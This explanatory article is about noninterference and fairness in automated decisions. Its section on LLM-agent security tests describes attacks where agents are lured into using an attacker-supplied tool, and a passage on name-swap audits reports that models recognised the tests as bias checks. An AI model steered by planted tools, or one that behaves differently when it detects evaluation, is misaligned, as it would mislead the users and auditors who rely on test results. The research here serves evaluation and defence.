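A permutation test assumes that an input has no effect and measures the evidence against that assumption, so it isn't designed to prove irrelevance. Tschantz and colleagues note that proving noninterference by experiment would require checking every statistic for every possible sequence of inputs. They think it is more promising to use experiments to build a theory of how the system works, then prove noninterference within that theory. That conclusion could be wrong if the theory is wrong.

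### Effects that arise outside the program

When an experiment finds an effect on Google's advertisements, it can't show whether Google or an advertiser is responsible. Carnegie Mellon University, where the two Dattas worked, said the gender result might reflect advertisers' preferences or an unintended consequence of machine learning.

The rehabilitation advertisements probably have an explanation of this kind. The websites that the browsers visited included the centre's own, and companies can pay to advertise to people who have visited their sites. The centre may therefore have asked Google to show its advertisements to past visitors, in which case Google need not have classified anyone as interested in substance abuse.

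Whichever company is responsible, someone who visits these websites on a shared computer may still reveal those visits to the next person who reads the news there.

### Security tests for language-model agents

Researchers usually use noninterference to keep secrets from reaching an output, but it can also be used to keep trivial details from affecting the result of a security test. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, apply it to tests of agents, which are language models that plan tasks and use software tools. They call the trivial details content-free state and require that, for every test case, any two values of this state give the same probabilities of each verdict. They call this requirement decision noninterference.

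The main example is Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 test cases. In each, the agent has two harmless tools and a third supplied by an attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool. The content-free state is the hash seed, a number that is unrelated to the agent or the attack and that the programming language Python normally picks at random each time it starts.

Bounite and Iklassov ran seven agents on their own computers, set up so that repeating a run with the same seed gave identical results. This let them restart the system with only one input changed, which the auditor of a website can't do. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but the share of successful attacks never moved by more than 5 percentage points, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. For one agent, two seeds gave different verdicts in 7% of cases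 but exactly the same success rate, so someone who looked only at the average would have found no effect, as with the lender's reversed rule.

Bounite and Iklassov traced the effect to the order in which the agent sees its tools. The benchmark stores the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order, and the seed determines the order in which Python lists them. In 5,439 comparisons, two different seeds produced the same order, and the verdict was the same every time. All 1,313 changed verdicts came from the other 15,331 comparisons. When they changed the code so that the order no longer depended on the seed, changing the seed from 0 to 1 changed no verdicts for any of the seven agents.

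The new code shuffles the tools using a secret key that the tester draws at random. If the seed can reach the agent only through the order of the tools, this guarantees noninterference for every seed, including untested ones. Listing the tools alphabetically would also have removed the seed's influence, but it would have introduced a bias by always putting the attackers' tools first. Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones, and in this benchmark only the attackers' tools have names that begin with a capital. For one agent, changing from reverse alphabetical to alphabetical order raised the number of successful attacks from 118 to 193 out of 400.

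Random keys also make it possible to test whether a defence works. With six runs of the defended agent and six of the undefended one, each under its own key, there are 924 ways to assign the labels "defended" and "undefended" to the runs. A difference in either direction counts, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002.

One defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On one agent, it lowered the success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. Bounite and Iklassov first applied a deliberately strict test. A drop passes only if it is larger than the seed could have caused had every changed verdict counted against the defence. That limit was 25.8 points, so they reported the effect as "not attributable", which they stress does not mean "no effect". They then ran the agent with and without the defence under the same eight new keys. The defence lowered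 the success rate under every key, by 4.8 points on average, with a p-value of 0.016 after correction for two tests.

Companies' online models are harder to test this way because they may give different answers to the same input. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated a run with nothing changed, 13.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts and 8.1% of Gemini 4 Argon's changed. A single pair of runs with different verdicts therefore doesn't prove that the altered input had an effect, and the tester has to compare how often each verdict occurs over many runs with and without the change.

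### Names on job applications

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. Researchers now do the same with language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to decide whether to invite candidates to a telephone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. Each pair had the same education and work history, but one application had a randomly chosen name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans.

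The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The name changed its decision in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. The 13 models released since 2024 showed either no significant gap or a gap favouring Black-sounding names, which reached 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

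A model with no significant gap can still respond to names. For each of the newer models, Gao and colleagues report different decisions on at least 547 pairs, or 2.3%. They turned off random word choice to make the models deterministic. If that worked, each of these pairs would violate noninterference, but online models can vary even with that setting. Submitting some applications twice with the same name would show how many of the differences are due to chance.

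Similar audits have produced different results about which groups models favour. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites two examples. In one, which used over 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female names. In the other, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical emergencies, varying only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

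After their null result, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether they could rule out effects as large as those in an earlier study of charitable aid, where models had rated Black applicants 0.090 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 and ranked Asian applicants 0.067 places lower. They ruled out a rating effect of that size in hiring, lending and medical emergencies. They could rule out the ranking effect only in hiring, after collecting more data. In lending and medical emergencies, their data could not exclude ranking penalties smaller than 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so an effect as large as the earlier one could still exist.

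To check that their method could detect effects, they added artificial ones to the medical rankings. They measured an added difference of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second measurement was too uncertain to rule out zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognise simple audits. When asked to rank four applications that differed only in the name, the models always ranked them as tied. Asked later what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties need not reflect special caution about race. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix applications of different quality, and the models then mentioned being tested, without being asked, only 2% of the time. In these rankings, candidates gained 0.11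 places from being listed first, an effect at least about as large as that of any group of names.

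## What irrelevance means for privacy and discrimination

A lender might promise to ignore an applicant's group in order to protect the applicant's privacy or to avoid discrimination. Either way, the promise is that the group entry will not affect the decision. In their 2018 paper, Datta and colleagues argue that the main standards in both fields rest on either causal irrelevance or statistical independence:

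| | The input has no effect on the output | The output is independent of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Nobody uses the private fact | The output does not disclose the private fact |
| Discrimination | Core of disparate treatment | Core of disparate impact |

Disparate treatment is the US legal term for treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected attribute. Disparate impact is a disproportionate effect on a protected group, which can arise even from a rule that never mentions the group. Other countries, including the UK, call this indirect discrimination.

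For the first column, Datta and colleagues require irrelevance in every population, which is equivalent to noninterference for a deterministic program. The group-blind rule meets this standard but fails both standards in the second column. In the lender's pool, the lower-cutoff rule fails the first-column standard but meets both in the second.

Privacy usually concerns facts people can keep to themselves, such as a medical diagnosis, whereas discrimination often concerns public ones, such as an applicant's race or sex. Privacy covers what others know about a person as well as what they do with that knowledge. An employer may know about a diagnosis but ignore it when choosing whom to promote. If the employer does use it, an observer who doesn't know how the employer decides may still learn nothing about the diagnosis from the decision.

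Independence can be a very demanding privacy standard. Datta and colleagues point out that it would forbid publishing whether someone smokes, even if nobody consulted the person's medical records, because smoking is associated with cancer.

Protecting privacy can also make discrimination worse. Datta and colleagues cite research by Agan and Starr suggesting that when employers can't see criminal records, they may use race as a substitute for them. Banning discrimination can reduce the need for secrecy. If health insurers can't charge more for existing illnesses, patients have less reason to hide them.

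### What the legal tests add

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from refusing to hire someone, or dismissing them, "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Datta and colleagues read "because" causally, so that complying means making these attributes irrelevant to the decision: they must have no effect on it. They acknowledge that this reading leaves out much of the law.

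One omission is intent. In 1977, the Supreme Court called proof of a discriminatory motive critical to disparate treatment, although courts can sometimes infer the motive from differences in treatment. If an employer has an unconscious bias against women, sex affects its hiring decisions without the employer intending it to. Datta and colleagues consider it unclear whether this counts as disparate treatment. They suspect that courts rarely have to decide, because such a bias is hard to prove and disparate impact offers plaintiffs an easier route. For programs, they replace intent with cause, since it is debatable whether a machine can intend anything.

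The law also allows exceptions. A gym can usually defend hiring only women to work in its women's locker room, even though sex affects the decision. An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is a business necessity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company lost because it required a high-school diploma that had little to do with competence in the jobs.

Another difference is that a plaintiff usually has to prove what happened in one case. Under the lower-cutoff rule, the group entry affects some decisions in the lender's pool, but an applicant in group 0 with a low score would have been refused with either entry. Only applicants with middle scores can show that the entry changed the decision on their own application. According to Datta and colleagues, a US plaintiff gets no damages if the employer shows that it would have rejected them anyway for a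 lawful reason.

An input's irrelevance across a population does not rule out an individual's discrimination claim either. The reversed rule refuses a high scorer in group 1 because of the group entry, even though the effects cancel across the pool. Noninterference protects individuals better, at least when the program is deterministic.

Tschantz (2022) explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had a policy of bringing disparate-impact cases only if the disparity also appeared in an employer's overall results. The policy did not bind private plaintiffs. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, but an executive order can't repeal Title VII.

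Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. A lending program could therefore satisfy noninterference and still be subject to this restriction.

### The 80 percent rule

US employment law has a numerical test for disparate impact. If one group's rate of a favourable outcome, such as being hired, is less than 80% of another group's, the employer may have to explain the difference. Datta and colleagues state that a system passes this test exactly when it satisfies epsilon-independence with e^−ε = 0.8, or ε ≈ 0.22. With this ε, their definition requires the probability of every outcome to differ by at most a factor of 1.25 between groups.

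The equivalence holds for hiring alone, but not for hiring and rejection together. Suppose an employer hires most applicants from both groups:

| Outcome | Group 0 | Group 1 | Smaller rate divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 95% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Rejected | 5% | 10% | 0.50 |

The employer easily passes the 80 percent rule. But applicants in group 1 are twice as likely to be rejected, so the smallest ε that covers both outcomes is ln 2, or 0.69.

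A system that keeps every outcome within a factor of 1.25 must pass the rule. The converse is also true when the two hiring rates add up to 100% or less, because the rejection rates are then at least as close in proportion as the hiring rates. For example, hiring rates of 40% and 32% have a ratio of 0.80, while the rejection rates of 60% and 68% have a ratio of 0.88. The two tests can therefore disagree only when an employer hires a large share of applicants.

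When a decision harms only a few people, the ratio of favourable outcomes between two groups can be close to 1 even if one group is harmed much more often. If a company dismisses 5% of one group and 10% of another, it keeps 95% and 90%. The ratio is about 0.95, although members of the second group are twice as likely to lose their jobs.

### Ignoring an input but using a proxy

Critics consider irrelevance too weak mainly because a program can ignore an input and use a proxy for it instead. In the town where group 1 lives in the north and group 0 in the south, a lender that approves all northerners and no one else satisfies noninterference for the group entry, but it still approves everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0.

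Privacy has the same problem. In 2012, privacy advocates criticised the department store Target for predicting from customers' shopping which of them were pregnant, and then marketing baby products to them. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, proposed a definition of proxy use that covers such cases. A program has proxy use of an attribute if one of its intermediate calculations meets two conditions:

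- **Proxy:** the result of the calculation perfectly predicts the attribute, and the attribute perfectly predicts the result.
- **Use:** changing that result, with the program's other inputs fixed, can change the output.

The lender's test for a northern address meets both conditions. The second is interference, applied to a step inside the program rather than to an input.

Comparing outcomes would not always reveal a proxy. Suppose a retailer's program infers from purchases which customers are pregnant, and half of the pregnant customers and half of the others look at the retailer's advertisements. The program shows advertisements for baby products to pregnant customers who look at advertisements and to non-pregnant customers who don't. Half of each group gets these advertisements, so getting them is statistically independent of pregnancy, even though the program infers pregnancy and acts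 on it. This is the reversed rule with purchases in place of the group entry. Datta and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an auditor needs to see the program's code.

The definition of proxy use requires prediction in both directions because almost any attribute can be predicted from enough data. A full postcode may reveal a person's race, but a program might use postcodes only to separate suburbs from city centres, in a region where both have the same racial mix. Race does not predict the result of that calculation, so its use of postcodes is not proxy use.

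Perfect proxies are rare, so Datta and colleagues also measure both conditions on a scale from 0 to 1. The association between a result and an attribute is their mutual information divided by the total information in the pair. The influence of a result is the probability that the output changes when we replace the result with a randomly chosen person's result. In the group-blind rule, the result of checking whether the score is high has an association with group of only 0.03 but an influence of 0.47. In the town divided by address, the association is 1.

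### What the proxy detector found

Datta and colleagues built a tool that searches a program's code for calculations that are strongly associated with a protected attribute and strongly influence the program's output. They tested it on a model that predicts income from US census data on about 48,000 adults, with marital status as the protected attribute. They had removed marital status from the data before training, but the model used a family relationship field that contained nearly the same information.

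They then removed that field and retrained the model. The new model still used a proxy, this time a combination of age, sex and investment losses, with an association and an influence of about 0.1.

The tool can repair a program by replacing part of it with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. To test this, Datta and colleagues inserted a calculation that predicted students' alcohol use into a model that predicted their grades. The tool found the calculation every time. The more influence the calculation had, the more the repair changed the model's predictions.

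A person still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a separate model of students' grades, the tool identified short study time as a proxy for alcohol use. Datta and colleagues considered this use appropriate because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model for advertising contraceptives in Indonesia, which used a woman's education level in a way that was associated with whether she was Muslim.

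According to *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), US law does not treat voluntary characteristics such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they are strongly correlated with race.

The tool examines single expressions, so it may also miss many separate calculations that each have little influence but together can have a large effect.

### Why the definition depends on how the program is written

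Two programs that always give the same output can differ in whether they have proxy use. This seems like a defect, but Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on what a program computes can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

1. If a program takes the attribute as an input and its output depends on it, the program uses the attribute.
2. Replacing an input with a calculation that always gives the same value does not remove the use.
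3. Adding or removing an input that has no effect makes no difference.
4. If all the inputs together are independent of the attribute, the program does not use it.

A small example shows the conflict. Let Z be an applicant's group and Y a fair coin flip recorded on the form. The form also contains a code, W := Y xor Z. By the first requirement, a program that outputs W xor Z uses the group. We can replace Z with W xor Y, which always equals it, and by the second requirement the program still uses the group. But the output is now W xor W xor Y, which equals Y. The code W has no effect, so the third requirement lets us remove it. The remaining program reports a coin flip, and by the fourth requirement it does not use the group.

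Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by looking at the calculations in the code. The program has proxy use when it is written as W xor (W xor Y), because it calculates the group as an intermediate step, but not when it is written as Y. A programmer could therefore hide a proxy by rewriting the program, so the researchers assume that the operator is not trying to evade the tool.

### Disagreements about what a proxy is

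Tschantz questions whether prediction in both directions is necessary. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker's number reveals its user's sex. But sex does not predict the number, because each room has many lockers, so the number is not a proxy under the 2017 definition. The researchers who proposed that definition replied that the number can be used to calculate the locker room, which is a proxy.

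The definition can also seem too broad. A program that predicts which exit a gym user will want might use the user's locker room as an input because one exit is closer to that room. Under the definition, this is proxy use of sex, even though the locker room is useful for its location and not for what it reveals about sex. Tschantz gives a similar example for definitions based on correlation. The result of a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia is associated with race, but a doctor uses it because the gene causes the disease.

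Some researchers therefore count a variable as a proxy only if the attribute can affect it. Tschantz objects that this would exclude obvious proxies. An employer that wants to avoid high healthcare costs might favour applicants who are willing to collect shopping carts. Good health contributes to both that willingness and low healthcare costs, but the low costs don't cause the willingness.

Whether a program uses a proxy also depends on which population we consider. A variable used by a program sold throughout the US might be correlated with race in the country as a whole, uncorrelated in Georgia, and correlated again in Atlanta. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition and covers a group of related concerns. Noninterference for an input is unambiguous, but it doesn't address any of these concerns.

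### Outputs that have to depend on a secret

Noninterference can also be too strong. A program that checks passwords has to accept the right password and reject others, so its output must depend on the stored password. Even a good checker leaks something. Teuber and Beckert consider a system with three equally likely passwords. Before trying any, an attacker has a 1/3 chance of guessing the right one. After one try, the attacker either knows the password or has two left to choose from, so the chance of naming it correctly is

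1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

They describe a weaker requirement called restricted information flow. It divides cases into classes and requires the program to ignore the protected input within each class. If R(x, a) is the class for protected input x and other inputs a, the requirement is that for all x1, x2 and a,

if R(x1, a) = R(x2, a), then s(x1, a) = s(x2, a).

For the password checker, x is the stored password and a is the one the user types. We can use two classes, match and mismatch. The checker must then respond to every wrong guess in the same way, whatever the stored password is. A checker that reported how many letters were right would violate this requirement. But the requirement doesn't limit the number of guesses, so an attacker who can keep trying will eventually find the password.

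Teuber and Beckert apply the same idea to their loan program, which refuses applicants aged 60 or over with scores of 6 or 7 but approves younger people with those scores. A lender might argue that people near retirement need to repay faster, so they should have better scores. If older applicants with those two scores are put in one class and everybody else in another, the lender may treat the two classes differently, but it may not treat a 65-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same score differently.

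The strictness of the requirement depends on how people are divided into classes. It is the same as noninterference if everyone is in one class, but any program passes if each person has a separate class. A regulator would therefore have to examine the reasons for the classes as well as the proof that the program respects them.

Restricted flow still makes sense as a limit on how the program uses the protected input. But as Favier's counterexample showed, it can't replace checking the approval rates within each class.

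### Changing the attribute instead of the input

To test whether an attribute is irrelevant, we change its entry on a form without changing anything about the person. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) propose changing the attribute itself, along with everything it affects. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if its probabilities would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

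Their model needs an equation for each characteristic that the attribute affects. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what we know about the person to infer the background variables, such as talent or temperament.
2. Set the attribute to another value, and keep those background variables as they are.
3. Recalculate the person's other characteristics, then the decision.

One of their examples is the model for Teuber and Beckert's car-insurance case. Aggressive drivers and people of a certain race both tend to prefer red cars, but only aggression leads to accidents. To put numbers on this, let aggression be U and let race, A, be 0 or 1. A person's liking for red cars is X := A + U. Consider someone with an aggression of 3 and a race of 1, whose liking for red cars is therefore 4:

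| Predicted risk | As things are | Change only the race entry to 0 | Change race to 0 and recalculate X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| X − A | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first formula does not use the race entry, so it satisfies noninterference, but it charges this person more because of their race. The second uses the entry to remove the effect of race on the choice of car, so it is counterfactually fair but violates noninterference. An insurer can't satisfy both standards by using X in a formula like these. It would need a measure of aggression that race does not affect.

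In the lender example, the choice between the standards could matter to many people. Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers credit scores, and this effect explains the whole difference in scores between the groups. If the members of group 1 had belonged to group 0, half of them would have had high scores instead of a quarter. The group-blind rule's decision would therefore have been different for at least a quarter of them, even though the rule never uses the group entry.

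### Why compare individuals?

One could instead set the attribute for the whole population and compare the probabilities of each decision. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a program could discriminate strongly against half the population and equally in favour of the other half without changing the average. The reversed rule raises the same problem for causal irrelevance. Noninterference solves it by holding the other inputs fixed, while counterfactual fairness holds the person's background variables fixed and lets the other inputs change.

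Counterfactual fairness can even rule out a perfectly accurate prediction. Suppose employers' prejudice makes it harder for one group to find work, and unemployment makes people more likely to default on loans. A lender that predicted every default correctly would still treat some people worse because of their group. Kusner and colleagues would base the lender's decisions on characteristics that group membership does not affect.

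They tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They assumed that race and sex affected all three. One fair model inferred each student's hidden "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The other used the part of the earlier grades and exam scores that race and sex did not predict.

| Model | Typical prediction error |
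|---|---|
| All the data, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Fair model using the unexplained part of each result | 0.918 |
| Fair model using inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models were slightly less accurate. Whether they were fair depends on the assumptions, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge are generally impossible to test fully. Infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even if researchers can experiment on every variable. A proof of noninterference needs no such assumptions, because the program's code supplies the equations.

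### Which effects of an attribute are fair?

Not every effect of an attribute seems unfair. In a 1970s dispute over admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, men and women had applied to different courses. Someone who thinks applicants chose their courses freely may want to exclude the effect of that choice from a measure of discrimination. A version of counterfactual fairness allows this by holding selected characteristics fixed while the attribute changes.

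That choice can decide which program looks fairer. Teuber and Beckert compared two loan programs in an invented model where older and younger people live in different areas, and area affects credit scores. One program used only the score. The other also refused older applicants with scores of 6 or 7. They calculated how many applicants would get a different decision at some other age:

| Program | Area changes with age | Area held fixed |
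|---|---|---|
| Score only | 27% | 0% |
| Score and age | 23% | 19% |

If the effect of area is unfair, the program that uses age does slightly better, because its stricter treatment of older applicants partly offsets the advantage their areas give them. If the effect of area is fair, the program that ignores age is clearly better. The code is the same in both columns, so we can't tell which comparison is right by analyzing the code alone.

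### Can anyone intervene on race?

Many critics think counterfactual fairness starts from a mistaken idea of race and sex. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, focuses on modularity, the assumption that we can change one part of a causal model without changing the rest. A model that includes sex as a variable treats it as a trait that exists on its own and then causes social differences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. By analogy, having an employer is part of being an employee, not an effect of it, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if we removed the employer and kept the employee.

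According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Kohler-Hausmann makes the related criticism that these counterfactuals reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), add that we must choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. It is unclear, for example, whether a person of another race would have had the same parents or grown up in the same town.

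Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They interpret an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. One example is changing the name on a job application, which changes the race that an employer perceives.

*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) builds on work by Greiner and Rubin to develop the idea of perception, and recommends specifying what is changed and when. If the change happens when an employer first reads an application, the applicant's education and work history are already fixed. This makes the question clear enough to test in an experiment, but it leaves out any discrimination that affected the applicant's education.

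The objection doesn't apply to interventions on the input, since nobody needs a theory of race to change an entry on a form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument therefore casts doubt on attempts to calculate how much of the difference in credit scores is due to group membership, but not on a finding that the group entry has no effect on the lender's program's output. The critics still consider the difference in scores important, but they think people must agree on what the social category is before deciding what would be fair to its members.
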